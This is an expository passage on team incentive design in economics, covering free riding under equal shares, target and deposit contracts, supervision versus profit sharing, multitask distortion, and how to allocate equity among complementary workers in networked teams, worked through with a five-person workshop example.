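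*Efficient and nearly efficient partnerships* (Legros and Matthews, 1993) gives the exact condition for full efficiency, and many partnerships meet it, including teams whose output depends on the scarcest input. Suppose each chair needs equal work from all N partners, so output x is the smallest of their efforts. One more chair then takes more effort from everybody, and the first best is eᵢ = 1/(N·c). A partner with a share of 1/N chooses exactly that if he expects the others to do the same, because slacking would reduce the team's output to his level of effort. Equal shares therefore lose no efficiency here. Holmstrom's theorem does not apply because it assumes that each worker's effort always adds to output.

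Even when partners can learn nothing from a shortfall, Legros and Matthews show that they can come close to the first best if one of them occasionally shirks on purpose. The lecture notes *Moral Hazard* give a simple version for two partners with c = 1 and no noise. Under the plan, the finisher always works at the first-best level. The joiner does too, except in one month out of 100, which he picks at random and keeps secret, when he idles. If the takings are at least $10,000, the joiner receives (x − 1)²/2, in units of $10,000, and the finisher gets the rest. When the finisher does his part, this payment exactly covers the joiner's cost of effort however hard he works, so the joiner is willing to follow the plan.

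The finisher would like to do about half as much work. In most months no one could tell, but in a month when the joiner idles, the takings would fall below $10,000, which would show that the finisher had worked less. If he then has to pay the joiner about $241,000, he prefers to do the full amount. He never pays this penalty, and the average surplus is $9,950 a month, compared with $7,500 under equal shares. The joiner's net gain is zero, but the finisher could pay him a fixed sum each month.

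According to the MIT notes, the plan requires very unnatural behaviour from at least one partner, and the fine grows without limit as the surplus approaches the first best. Legros and Matthews conclude that only the partners' ability to pay limits how close they can get to the first best. If the finisher cannot pay any fine, the joiner has to idle in about 29% of months. The surplus is then about $8,540, which is still more than under equal shares, although the finisher gets all of it. Noise is a more serious problem, because an honest finisher would fall below $10,000 in about half of the months when the joiner idles.

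Noise can also help partners if one person's slacking changes the odds of different output levels differently from another's. A careless joiner might cause an occasional disaster, while a slow finisher slightly reduces output every month. Legros and Matsushima (1991) give the exact condition under which a partnership with random output can reach the first best. They also find that, under limited liability, only the average amount that partners can lose matters, not how they divide it. Noise does not help in the workshop model, because an extra unit of effort raises expected output by one whoever supplies it. The workers' expected pay can therefore rise by only one in total, but the first best requires it to rise by N.

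### Contracts that colleagues cannot see

So far we have assumed that each worker knows the others' contracts. Buffa, Liu and White observe in *Privacy and Team Incentives* (2024) that real contracts are usually private, so a principal can weaken one worker's incentives without telling the others.

Under the deposit contract, once both workers have paid their $12,000, the owner has to give the joiner a dollar for every dollar that the finisher adds. She and the finisher can therefore both gain from a private deal in which he stops working. If she offers him $7,000 on top of what his contract pays, he is $2,000 better off and she is $3,000 better off, while the joiner loses $10,000.

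The problem also affects ordinary shares when workers make each other more productive. A larger share for the finisher then encourages the joiner too, but only if the joiner knows about it. When contracts are private, the owner does not get this second benefit, so she gives the finisher a smaller share than she would if contracts were public. The joiner expects this and works less.

Buffa and colleagues propose that the principal give the most skilled worker a budget and let him write the others' contracts, so that he at least knows what they have signed. This raises effort, output and pay, but he can keep some of the budget as rent. The principal therefore prefers the arrangement only if contracts are opaque enough, workers differ enough in skill and output responds strongly enough to effort. She would never prefer it if everyone could see all the contracts.

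### Why small teams can write better contracts

When output doesn't depend on luck, a target contract works as well for fifty workers as for two. Rasmusen and Zenger therefore studied how noise could put large teams at a disadvantage. In their model, each worker chooses high or low effort, his contribution also depends on chance, and the principal sees only the total. She punishes everyone if the total falls below a threshold. As in a statistical test, she can make two kinds of error: missing a slacker or punishing a team in which everyone worked. They prove that if the contracts for a large and a small team are equally likely to catch a slacker, the large team's contract punishes innocent workers more often.

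Suppose each worker's monthly output varies by chance with a standard deviation of $5,000, independently of his colleagues', and an idle worker lowers the team's output by $10,000. The owner punishes the team whenever its output falls below what she would expect with one worker idle, so she catches a lone idler half the time. She also punishes teams in which nobody is idle, in 8% of months for a team of two, 19% for a team of five and 33% for a team of twenty.

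If the contract works, nobody slacks, so the owner punishes only innocent workers. Workers will want higher wages to make up for this risk, and those wages are a cost to the owner whenever punishment hurts the workers more than it benefits her, as dismissal does. Rasmusen and Zenger's result holds for any contract built from a finite number of such thresholds, including those with a cap on penalties, so they did not need to find the best contract to prove it. The result requires the total noise to grow with the team. If σ² were the same for any N, an idle worker would be equally easy to detect in a team of any size.

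They argue that a large company can't avoid this problem by paying each department for its own results, because a department's output also depends on other departments and on management. They expect large firms to rely on fixed wages, supervision and easily observed qualifications, and small firms to tie pay to performance and attract more talented workers.

They tested this on American workers in the 1979 Current Population Survey. For someone with two years at a firm, another year of service went with 1.84% more pay in firms with at least 1,000 employees and 1.30% more in firms with fewer than 25. Tenure, education and similar characteristics also explained less of the variation in pay in the smallest firms (36%, against 40% to 45% in larger ones), which fits the idea that small firms base pay more on performance. Full-time workers not paid by the hour worked 2.4 hours a week longer in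 the smallest firms than in the largest.

This evidence is indirect because the survey did not measure performance pay, and long hours are a rough guide to effort. Hourly workers, whose time the employer already pays for, also worked 0.85 hours a week more in the smallest firms, so something other than incentive contracts must explain part of the gap.

Team size is much less of a problem when the owner can measure what each person produces. Rauh's *The O-ring theory of the firm* models a firm with specialised workers in which one person's slacking can do great damage. Moral hazard keeps this firm smaller than the first best only if the owner can monitor just the team's output. If she can monitor individual output, the firm tends to be large, with weak incentives and low pay.

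## When does a share beat a fixed wage?

A worker paid a share of the team's output keeps only part of what his own effort adds and bears part of the team's luck. A risk-averse worker on his own should get a share of 1/(1 + r·c·σ²), where r is his risk aversion, c is how steeply his cost of effort rises, and σ² is the variance of output. N equal partners get 1/N each. A workshop owner has to deal with both the workers' risk aversion and the division of output among them, but she can also pay a fixed wage and hire a foreman.

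### Risk and team size in one calculation

Suppose the owner pays each of N workers a fixed amount w plus the same share b of output x = Σeⱼ + ε. She cannot give away more than the whole output, so N·b is at most one, and she keeps whatever remains. Each worker chooses e = b/c, and the total surplus is

N·[b/c − b²/(2c) − r·b²σ²/2].

The expression in brackets is the surplus from a single worker. It rises with b up to the single-worker share and then falls, so the owner should raise b until she reaches that share or has no more output to give:

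b = the smaller of 1/N and 1/(1 + r·c·σ²).

The two limits on each worker's share are equal when N = 1 + r·c·σ². With c = r = 1, this threshold is two workers if the variance is 1 and five if it is 4. In the second case, each worker in a team of two should get 20%, leaving the owner 60%. In teams larger than the threshold, the workers should split all the output, and risk no longer affects the size of their shares, although it still makes them worse off.

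At b = 1/N the total surplus is

1/c − 1/(2cN) − r·σ²/(2N).

With c = r = σ² = 1, this comes to 0.5 for two workers, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred, or $5,000, $9,000 and $9,900 a month. The first best is 1, 5 and 50. Two workers lose $2,500 to free riding and the same amount to risk. Ten workers lose $40,500 to free riding and only $500 to risk, because each bears a tenth of the noise and the risk premium rises with the square of that share. If the noise does not grow with the team, free riding is by far the larger problem in all but the smallest firms.

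### What a foreman is worth

A fixed wage with nobody watching yields no effort in this model, so a wage needs supervision to compete with a share.

Suppose a foreman can secure first-best effort from everyone at a cost of m per worker. The workers then bear no risk, and each one adds 1/(2c) − m to the surplus. For a team that would otherwise hold all the shares, the wage is better when

m < (1 − 1/N)²/(2c) + r·σ²/(2N²).

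On the right-hand side, (1 − 1/N)²/(2c) is the loss per worker from free riding and r·σ²/(2N²) is each worker's risk premium. In the example, the fixed wage is better when m is below 0.25 for two workers, 0.41 for ten and 0.49 for a hundred. A worker can add at most 0.5 net of his effort, so supervision is worth having only when m is below 0.5. In a team of a hundred, it therefore beats equal shares in nearly every case where it is worth having.

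For the five-person workshop, the threshold is $3,400 a month per worker, or $17,000 in total. The owner could even have one of the five watch the others instead of producing. The remaining four would create $20,000 of surplus a month at full effort. If watching cost the fifth worker $5,000 a month, the same as full effort, the workshop would still be $7,000 a month better off than under equal shares.

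The foreman doesn't have to be perfect either. In a team of a hundred, a foreman who gets each worker to put in a tenth of the first-best effort creates about $950 per worker before subtracting his own cost, while a 1% share creates $99 per worker.

Limited liability makes a fixed wage even more attractive to the owner. If the workers are indifferent to risk but cannot pay for their places, her best choice is to give them half the output to share, which earns her a profit of 1/(4c), or $2,500 a month, however many she employs. With ten workers, she would rather pay a fixed wage and supervise them if supervision costs up to $4,750 per worker. If the ten workers owned the firm in equal shares, they would give up supervision once it cost more than $4,050 per worker.

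All of this assumes that the foreman knows what people should be doing. When he doesn't, Prendergast's argument for letting workers choose their tasks and paying them for output applies, and it gets stronger as jobs get more complex. Choosing between two equally promising tasks is worth about 0.56σ, where σ here measures how much the payoffs vary, and choosing among three is worth about 0.85σ. Prendergast takes the cost of supervision as given and doesn't estimate it.

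A small share of output is a weak incentive to choose the right task, just as it is a weak incentive to work hard. A worker who receives the full value of his output will give up a task he privately prefers by an amount B if another is worth more than B extra to the firm. With a share of 1/N, he will switch only if the other task is worth more than N·B extra. In a team of a hundred, a preference worth $100 a month to the worker can therefore cost the firm up to $10,000 a month.

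### Noise that grows with the team

So far we have assumed that output is as noisy for a team of two as for a team of a hundred, which is hard to believe. If each worker's contribution is subject to independent luck with variance s², the output of a team of N has variance N·s². If everyone's contribution depends on the same luck, such as the state of the housing market, the standard deviation of output grows in proportion to N, so the variance is N²·s².

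With c = r = s² = 1, each worker's best share is 1/(1 + N) under independent luck and 1/(1 + N²) under common luck. Both are below 1/N, so an outside owner now keeps part of the output at every team size. Ten workers together receive 91% of the output under independent luck and about 10% under common luck. For a hundred workers, the figures are 99% and 1%.

The table shows the surplus from the best shares, in dollars a month. The number in brackets is the cost of supervision per worker below which a fixed wage does better.

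| Workers | First best | Same noise at every size | Independent luck | Common luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 5,000 (2,500) | 3,333 (3,333) | 2,000 (4,000) |
| 10 | 50,000 | 9,000 (4,100) | 4,545 (4,545) | 495 (4,950) |
| 100 | 500,000 | 9,900 (4,901) | 4,950 (4,950) | 50 (5,000) |

Under common luck, the surplus from shares shrinks as the firm grows, and for a hundred workers it would not pay for the paperwork.

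A supervised wage beats a share when supervising a worker costs less than the combined loss per worker from free riding and risk under a share. That loss is small only when few people share the output and either the output is fairly predictable or the workers don't much mind risk. In a large team, a share wins only if supervision would cost nearly as much as the worker produces net of his effort, or if nobody can supervise him.

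### Adding pay for each person's own work

An owner who can measure each worker's output, even badly, has a third option. Suppose she sees eᵢ plus noise with variance v, and pays β for each unit of this measure on top of the share b. The worker now chooses e = (b + β)/c, and the best bonus rate is

β = (1 − b)/(1 + r·c·v).

In a team of ten with c = r = σ² = v = 1, each person's measure is as noisy as the whole team's takings. Shares alone yield $9,000 a month, bonuses alone (β = 0.5) yield $25,000, and shares of a tenth combined with bonuses of 0.45 yield $29,250. Adding shares to bonuses helps because the shares give each worker a second, independent reason to work, at very little risk.

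Bonuses based on individual measures can beat a small share of output even when the measures are very noisy. With ten workers, bonuses alone do better than shares alone unless the standard deviation of the measure exceeds about $21,000 a month, twice what a worker produces at the first best. With a hundred workers, the threshold is about $70,000.

### Who should hold the shares

In practice, these measures are better for some jobs than others, and some workers are more productive. Ozdenoren and Rubanov work out how a firm should divide its shares given these differences. Their model is the one above, with workers who differ in effort cost, risk aversion and the noise in their own measures, and with a risk-neutral outside investor who does no work. The firm chooses shares and bonuses to maximise total surplus. Everyone can pay whatever they owe under the contract, so there is no limited liability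 constraint.

They rank people by an ownership parameter, which with an outside investor present is

Dᵢ = 1/(cᵢ + 1/(rᵢ·vᵢ)).

It is higher for people whose effort is cheap and whose own performance is hard to measure. It also has a simple meaning. If worker i already receives his best bonus and holds a share b, then a little more of the firm in his hands raises the surplus at the rate

Dᵢ·(1 − b) − rᵢ·σ²·b,

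so Dᵢ is the gain from the first sliver. The firm should give each sliver to whoever gains most from it at that point. The investor's parameter is zero, because she does no work, and she receives shares only when another sliver in any worker's hands would cost more in risk than it brought in effort.

Suppose the five-person workshop consists of a designer, a salesman and three craftsmen, all with c = r = 1. The owner can judge the designer and the salesman only roughly, with a standard deviation of $30,000 a month, and the craftsmen quite well, with one of $5,000. The parameter is 0.9 for the designer and the salesman and 0.2 for a craftsman. The first 1% of the firm is therefore worth $90 a month in the designer's hands and $20 in a craftsman's. The best division depends on how noisy the takings are:

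| Standard deviation of monthly takings | Designer and salesman, each | Craftsmen, each | Outside investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| $10,000 | 41% | 6% | 0 |
| $20,000 | 18% | 5% | 49% |

In all three cases the craftsmen earn a bonus of 75% to 80% of their own measured output, while the designer and the salesman earn 5% to 8% of theirs. Ozdenoren and Rubanov point out that shares are in limited supply, since a share given to one person can't go to another. Bonuses have no such limit when an outsider pays them. Without an outsider, colleagues have to fund one another's bonuses and bear the noise in them, so the best bonuses are smaller.

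Ozdenoren and Rubanov use this reasoning to explain law and consulting partnerships, since partners do valuable work that is hard to measure. It also explains why managers get shares while people whose work is easier to count get bonuses. But it is disputed whether lawyers' work is hard to measure. The paper cites Hansmann, who doubts it because lawyers record their hours in detail, and Galanter and Palay, who argue that the quality of those hours is harder to judge than their number. Ozdenoren and Rubanov know of no direct test of how the measurability of a job affects the mix of shares and bonuses.

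The model also implies that outsiders should hold shares only if every worker holds some, but most listed companies have outside shareholders and many workers who hold none. Ozdenoren and Rubanov argue that workers' shares become so small in a large, risky firm that even a modest cost of setting them up would justify giving most workers none. They also suggest that employees may feel some ownership without holding stock, which would be hard to verify.

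Who holds shares in a large firm depends on how the variance of output grows with size. In one model, a firm expands by opening identical branches. If the variance grows more slowly than the number of branches, only the type of worker with the highest ownership parameter ends up holding shares, which could explain why lawyers own law firms and their clerks don't. If it grows in proportion, more types hold shares, and outsiders join them once the variance per branch is high enough. If it grows faster, as when all branches depend on the same market, outsiders end up owning nearly everything. These differences could explain why many studies find no significant link between firm size and profit sharing, although free riding should make large firms avoid it. A fair test would have to control for how risk grows with size.

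### When measured work crowds out the rest

The case for individual bonuses assumed that each worker has one task. Most workers have several, and some of those tasks don't show up in any measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, argue that this can make a flat wage the best contract even when part of the job can be measured well.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's simplest example is a contractor who remodels a house. He divides his time between finishing punctually, which the owner can check, and working with care and courtesy, which she can't write into a contract. How burdensome he finds the work depends only on the total time he spends, and up to some point he doesn't mind working. The job is worthless to her if he takes no care at all. If she pays any bonus for punctuality, he will spend no time on care, because only punctuality raises his pay. If she pays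 a fixed price, he has no reason to favor either and will divide his time as she asks. The fixed price is therefore best, even if he is indifferent to risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom contain penalties for delay, while commercial construction contracts, whose quality standards are easier to specify, often do.

The result depends on three strong assumptions: the tasks compete one for one for the worker's attention, the unmeasured task is indispensable, and he does a decent amount of work without incentives. When the tasks compete less directly, the best bonus falls but needn't reach zero. Suppose a joiner can be paid for quantity but not for quality, and cares enough about quality to give it some attention anyway. Suppose also that an extra unit of quantity raises the cost of the next unit of quality by half as much as it raises the cost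 of the next unit of quantity. With r = c = σ² = 1 and both tasks equally valuable, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives a bonus rate of 0.29, compared with 0.5 if the tasks didn't interfere. If quality is worth twice as much as quantity, the best rate is zero. Above that, the owner would want to charge him for quantity.

Performance pay can go wrong, as it has in some schools. Critics of tying teachers' pay to pupils' test scores feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, and some teachers cheated. Holmström reports that an investigation in Atlanta found cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of 56 schools, where 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers.

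An owner can avoid part of the problem by splitting the job. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, she should give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. This works only where the tasks can be separated, as when one teacher drills arithmetic and another teaches writing. A joiner can hardly leave the quality of his own joints to a colleague.

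They also treat the care of equipment as an unmeasured task. A worker on a piece rate has reason to run the machine hard and skip its maintenance, so if the firm owns the machine, it should pay him a fixed wage. If he owns the machine, he bears the loss when it wears out, and the firm can safely tie his pay strongly to output. It also needs to, because otherwise he would look after the machine too carefully and produce too little. Fast-food chains fit this pattern, since franchisees own the future value of their outlets and managers of company-owned outlets don't. At the time they wrote, franchisees paid the chain at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned outlets that were otherwise much the same typically had no explicit incentive on either sales or profit.

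### A noisy measure or a distorted one

The franchisee's position is the best argument for equity, because a claim on the whole value of a business rewards everything that adds to that value, including maintenance, goodwill and advice to a new colleague, without anyone having to list or measure these contributions. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker 2002) describes performance measures by their distortion, which is how badly they are aligned with what the principal wants, and their risk. In these terms, a firm's value is a noisy but nearly undistorted measure, while a piece count is precise but distorted.

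Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, puts this into a formula. Let dᵢ be the value of a unit of effort on task i, and yᵢ the amount by which that unit raises the measure. If the tasks cost the same and don't affect one another, the surplus from paying on the measure is

first-best surplus × (Σdᵢyᵢ)²/(Σdᵢ²·Σyᵢ²) × 1/(1 + r·σ²/Σyᵢ²).

The middle factor measures alignment. It equals one when the performance measure weights the tasks exactly as the principal does, and zero when the measure responds only to things she doesn't value. The last factor measures precision.

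Suppose the joiner works alone again, and speed and quality are equally valuable, with d = 1 for each. The first-best surplus is $10,000 a month. A count of finished pieces depends only on speed, so its alignment is a half. If its variance is 0.25, its precision is 0.8 and it yields $4,000 of that surplus. The workshop's takings depend on both speed and quality, so their alignment is one. If their variance is 1, their precision is two thirds and they yield about $6,670. The takings are the better measure as long as their variance is below 3.

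In a team, free riding reduces this advantage. A worker in the same position who holds half of the takings creates $6,250 a month, and one who holds a fifth creates $3,400, which is less than the $4,000 created under the piece count. With these numbers, the share is better for up to four partners and the piece count for five or more. The example favors the piece count, however, because a joiner who hurries takes no less care over quality. If speed and care compete for his attention, as the tasks do for Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor, the piece count can do worse than a flat wage. A share can't misdirect him, because it pays for both in proportion to their value.

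Equity can protect unmeasured work only if the firm keeps its other incentives weak. If a worker with 1% of the firm also gets a 10% commission, he earns eleven cents for each dollar of sales he makes and one cent for each dollar of customer goodwill he builds. His shares will not stop him from neglecting customers.

A distorted measure can also be the better choice for reasons that alignment alone doesn't capture. In one of Budde's examples, only one of two tasks has any value, but doing either makes the other easier. A measure that rewards both is distorted, and its noise has twice the variance of an accurate measure's. But the worker responds to it so strongly that a small incentive is enough, and the principal does better with it if the worker is risk-averse enough. Budde concludes that a measure's value depends on how well the resulting efforts match the first best.

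Firms face this choice when they pay executives. According to *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2007), evaluating a chief executive on accounting numbers instead of the stock price reduces risk but often makes incentives too short-term. Strengthening the incentive on a poorly measured part of the job encourages gaming and so doesn't correct the imbalance, according to *Misaligned Agents* (2026), but a firm can reduce the distortion through its choice of manager.

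Joint pay can also correct distorted measures of individual performance. *Teams versus individual accountability* (Corts 2007) considers two salespeople and two customers. Each customer needs both selling and aftercare. The two tasks are equally valuable, but one raises recorded sales γ times as much as the other. If each salesperson looks after one customer, a single commission rate has to motivate both tasks, which skews effort toward the task that raises recorded sales more. If one does the selling for both customers and the other does the aftercare, the firm can pay them at different rates. With γ = 2 and risk-neutral workers, this raises the surplus from 90% to 100% of the first best. But each worker's pay then depends on both customers, so it is noisier. If r and the variance of each customer's sales are both 1, the team arrangement is better only when γ is above about 3.5.

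Ownership shares could not reproduce this remedy, because with γ = 2 one worker must receive 100% of sales and the other 50%, and shares of a firm cannot add up to more than 100%. The remedy is an argument for group bonuses paid by an owner who can pay out more than a dollar for an extra dollar of sales. Group bonuses are common where work is organised in teams. Corts cites a study of American clothing manufacturers by Dunlop and Weil, in which 98% of firms with traditional assembly lines paid individual piece rates and none paid group incentives, while 80% of those with team production paid group incentives and 30% paid piece rates. The figures do not show whether poor measures of individual work led the firms to adopt teams.

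## Who should hold shares when workers make each other more productive?

So far, each worker's effort has added the same amount to output whatever his colleagues did. With risk-neutral workers and limited liability, the owner then gives away half of the output and earns $2,500 a month, regardless of the team's size or how she divides the half. Five workers with a tenth each produce as much as one worker with a half and four with nothing. As a group, the workers would rather share, because effort costs five equal shareholders a total of $250 a month, compared with $1,250 for a lone shareholder.

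Complementarity breaks this tie, because the owner's profit then depends on who holds the shares as well as on how many she gives away.

### A workshop with links

In *Equity Pay in Networked Teams*, Dasaratha and colleagues describe a team by the links between its members. The link Gᵢⱼ measures how strongly the work of i and the work of j reinforce each other, and it is zero if they don't. The team's performance is

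Y = Σeᵢ + θ·ΣGᵢⱼeᵢeⱼ,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of workers and θ sets the overall strength of the complementarities. In the main version of the model, Y determines the probability that a project succeeds. The results are the same if Y determines expected takings instead, provided that each worker receives a fixed share of them. The examples below use that version, with expected takings equal to Y and an effort cost of e²/2.

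One more unit of effort from worker i raises the takings by 1 plus θ times the link-weighted effort of his collaborators, and he keeps a fraction bᵢ of that. He therefore chooses

eᵢ = bᵢ·(1 + θ·ΣⱼGᵢⱼeⱼ).

Any set of shares leads to exactly one Nash equilibrium. A bigger share gives a worker a stronger reason to work even if his colleagues do nothing, and also makes him respond more to their effort. A worker with no shares makes no effort, however hard the others work.

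Suppose the workshop has only a joiner and a finisher, with θ = 1 and a link of 1. If the owner gives each a quarter of the takings, each chooses an effort of 1/3, and together they bring in $7,780 a month instead of the $5,000 they would bring in without the link. The owner keeps $3,890. If she gives one of them 40% and the other 10%, the takings fall to $6,710. If she gives one of them the full 50%, they fall to $5,000, because the other has no reason to work and the link adds nothing.

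She can do better by giving away more than half. Output grows in proportion to the total share when workers aren't linked, but faster when they are, because a larger share also makes a worker respond more to teammates' effort. The best total here is 63.5%, which raises the takings to $11,480 and her profit to $4,190. Dasaratha and colleagues prove that when the probability of success rises linearly with performance, the best total always lies between a half and one and increases with θ. If each improvement in performance adds less to that probability than the last, stronger complementarity can raise or lower the best total.

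Links also change what a larger team is worth to the owner. If everyone works with everyone else and every link is 1, she earns $4,190 with two workers, $5,670 with three and $8,400 with five, after giving away 64%, 72% and 81% of the takings respectively. Free riding remains, since each of the five holds only 16%, but a small share has more effect because four colleagues respond to the effort it produces. The comparison assumes that a newcomer works as closely with everybody as the others do, which becomes less plausible as a team grows.

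### Balancing the shares of collaborators

Most teams are less regular than this. For any pattern of links, Dasaratha and colleagues show that the best allocation meets a balance condition. For each worker who holds shares, add up the shares of his collaborators, weighting each by the strength of the link. The total must be the same for every shareholder:

ΣⱼGᵢⱼbⱼ = L.

If the owner gets the joiner to do a little more, each of his collaborators becomes slightly more productive and works harder in proportion to the shares he holds. The total response therefore depends on the sum of the collaborators' shares, each weighted by the strength of that collaborator's link to the joiner. If this sum were larger for the joiner than for the finisher, the owner could raise output by moving some equity from the finisher to the joiner, so the allocation would not be the best one.

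The condition determines how shares are divided among the workers who hold any. Dasaratha and colleagues call the solution equity centrality. It gives each of these workers a weight, chosen so that for every worker, the others' weights, multiplied by the strength of their links to that worker, add up to one. Shares and efforts are both proportional to these weights.

Suppose the joiner works with four other people who don't work with one another. Each of the four then has a total equal to the joiner's share, while the joiner's total is the sum of the other four shares. These totals are equal only if the joiner holds half of the workers' equity. The owner can divide the other half among the four in any way, including giving it all to one of them.

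The strength of the complementarities, θ, affects how much equity the owner gives away but not each worker's fraction of it. This is unusual for a network model. If shares were equal, a higher θ would widen the gap in effort between well-connected workers and the rest. The owner's choice of shares exactly offsets this effect.

### Why the best team is tight-knit

The balance condition applies only to people who hold shares, and several different groups within a firm may satisfy it. To choose among them, the owner can use the fact that, for a given total share s, output depends on the links only through L. In the workshop,

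Y = s·[1/(1 − θL) + θL/(2(1 − θL)²)],

which rises with L. The best group is the one whose members' collaborators hold as much equity as possible.

Any two shareholders must therefore either work together or have a collaborator in common who also holds shares. Suppose the joiner and the bookkeeper both held shares but had neither connection. No shareholder would work with both of them, so the joiner's collaborators and the bookkeeper's collaborators would together hold less than s. If g is the strongest link in the firm, 2L would then be less than g·s, and L less than g·s/2. But the owner can reach g·s/2 by dividing the same equity equally between the two people who share the strongest link, so she would never choose the team with the joiner and the bookkeeper.

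When all links between workers are equally strong, one optimal choice for the owner is to divide the equity equally among the largest group in which everybody works with everybody else. Giving equity to somebody outside the group dilutes the members' shares and adds too little effort to make up for it.

Other allocations may be just as good for the owner and better for the workers. In one example, ten people sit in a circle and each works with everyone except the person opposite. The owner gets the same L and the same output by giving equity to all ten or to five who all work with one another. With θ = 1 and half of the takings going to the workers, the takings are $11,110 a month either way and the workers receive $5,560. Their effort costs them $690 if five do the work and $350 if ten do, because each extra bit of effort is harder than the last. If the links among the five were even slightly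 stronger, the owner would strictly prefer to give equity only to them.

The result depends on the firm having only one measure of output. If it can also measure what each department produces, it can reward one department without diluting another, and Dasaratha and colleagues expect that larger and looser teams could then be best. A tight-knit team can include people who work apart, such as a designer in one city and a salesman in another, if each one's effort makes the other's more valuable.

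### Three workers, and a link that costs its owner money

The smallest case in which links affect who gets shares has three workers. Let the link between the joiner and the finisher be 1, the link between the joiner and the upholsterer 0.8, and the link between the finisher and the upholsterer G₂₃, which can be anything up to 0.8. The balance condition then gives

joiner: (1.8 − G₂₃)·L/1.6,

finisher: (0.2 + G₂₃)·L/(2G₂₃),

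upholsterer: (G₂₃ − 0.2)·L/(1.6·G₂₃).

The upholsterer gets shares only if G₂₃ is above 0.2. More generally, the person with the weakest links should get shares only if his two links together are stronger than the link between the other two. Otherwise it is better to give all the equity to the other two.

At G₂₃ = 0.3, the joiner receives 47% of the workers' equity, the finisher 42% and the upholsterer 11%. If each share is weighted by G, the total held by a worker's collaborators is about 51% for all three workers. For the joiner, this is the finisher's 42% plus 0.8 times the upholsterer's 11%. For the finisher, it is the joiner's 47% plus 0.3 times the upholsterer's 11%.

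The table shows what happens as the finisher and the upholsterer learn to work together better. θ is 1 throughout, and the owner chooses the most profitable total share in each case. Dollar amounts are per month.

| Link between finisher and upholsterer | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joiner's part of the workers' equity | 50% | 47% | 43% | 36% |
| Finisher's part | 50% | 42% | 37% | 36% |
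| Upholsterer's part | 0 | 11% | 20% | 27% |
| All workers' share of the takings | 63.5% | 63.7% | 64.8% | 67.1% |
| Expected takings | $11,480 | $11,640 | $12,430 | $14,520 |
| Owner's profit | $4,190 | $4,220 | $4,380 | $4,780 |
| Finisher's pay minus cost of effort | $2,560 | $2,340 | $2,320 | $2,740 |

The finisher's share of the equity falls as his own link gets stronger, until G₂₃ reaches about 0.69. When the upholsterer becomes worth including, his shares raise the equity around the joiner above the equity around the others, because he already works closely with the joiner. To restore the balance, the owner takes equity from the finisher, the joiner's other collaborator.

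The finisher also loses money, at least at first. When the link goes from 0.2 to 0.3, he is $220 a month worse off, although the takings go up. If he could choose, he might avoid learning to work with the upholsterer even if learning were free. The owner's profit cannot fall when a link gets stronger, and no worker could lose from a stronger link if shares were fixed. The finisher loses because the owner revises the shares afterwards. If she promised not to revise them, he would have no reason to hold back, but the equity would be divided less well.

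An owner who can improve only one working relationship should choose the one between the two workers who already hold the most equity. Dasaratha and colleagues prove that the gain in performance from slightly strengthening a link is proportional to the product of the two workers' shares. When G₂₃ is 0.3, a small improvement in the link between the joiner and the finisher raises performance four times as much as the same improvement in the link between the joiner and the upholsterer.

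These results assume that workers differ only in their links. If risk-neutral workers also differed in ability, an owner would give all the equity to the most productive one when there is no complementarity. Complementarity makes her weigh each worker's ability against his links, and the links eventually outweigh ability as θ grows.

### The three things that should balance

Dasaratha and colleagues drop most of these restrictions in the March 2026 version of *Incentive Design with Spillovers*. Workers may differ in ability, in their attitude to risk and in how hard they find the work, and performance can be almost any smooth function of their efforts. The owner sees only an outcome whose probability depends on performance, and she chooses a non-negative payment for each worker. When a project can only succeed or fail, she does best to pay nothing for failure, so each worker's payment for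 success is in effect an equity share.

At the best contract, the product

productivity × centrality × marginal utility of money

is the same for every worker whom the owner pays.

A worker's productivity here is how much one more unit of his effort raises performance while everyone else's effort stays the same. It depends on his ability and on how hard his collaborators are working.

A worker's centrality is the total effect on performance of giving him a slightly stronger reason to work. He works harder, his collaborators respond, their collaborators respond in turn, and so on, with each round usually smaller than the one before. How strongly each person responds depends on his own pay, so the owner changes everybody's centrality whenever she changes the contract.

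The marginal utility of money is the value a worker places on one more dollar. For a worker who dislikes risk, this value falls as his pay rises, so an extra dollar of bonus motivates him less if his bonus is already large.

If the product of productivity, centrality and the value of an extra dollar were higher for the joiner than for the finisher, the owner could raise performance at no cost by moving a dollar of success pay from the finisher to the joiner. As she moved more, an extra dollar would be worth less to the joiner and more to the finisher, until the products were equal. It follows that if two people value money in the same way, the one with the higher product of productivity and centrality earns more.

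In the three-person workshop, the workers are indifferent to risk, so a dollar is worth the same to all of them. Productivity and centrality are then equal for all three. At G₂₃ = 0.3, extra effort that would add $100 if a worker were alone raises the takings by $148 before his colleagues respond and by $218 after they do, whichever of the three he is. If the upholsterer's extra effort added less than the others', the owner would already have taken away some of his shares.

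The best division of shares also depends on how steeply each worker's cost of effort rises. In the July 2026 version of the paper, Dasaratha and colleagues divide the marginal utility of money by this steepness and call the result responsiveness. In the March version, they make the same adjustment in their measures of productivity and centrality, so the recommended contracts are the same in both.

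The condition does not account for outside offers. If a worker would leave unless he earned a certain amount, the owner must also consider that minimum and how each person's effort affects what his colleagues earn. Dasaratha and colleagues leave this case to future work. It probably matters most for the workers firms most want to keep, since they tend to have other offers.

### Paying for ability or for collaboration

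The balance condition doesn't yet tell an owner whom to pay, because all three of its factors depend on the contract. Dasaratha and colleagues get a more direct answer when two numbers describe each worker: his standalone productivity kᵢ, which is what his effort adds by itself, and hᵢ, which measures how much it helps everyone else. Performance is then

Y = Σkᵢeᵢ + (θ/2)·(Σhᵢeᵢ)²,

and the best success payments make each worker's marginal utility of money inversely proportional to

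kᵢ² + A₁kᵢhᵢ + A₂hᵢ²,

where A₁ and A₂ are the same for everybody. Both are close to zero when spillovers are weak, so only k matters. As spillovers approach the greatest strength at which an equilibrium exists, the last term swamps the others and only h matters.

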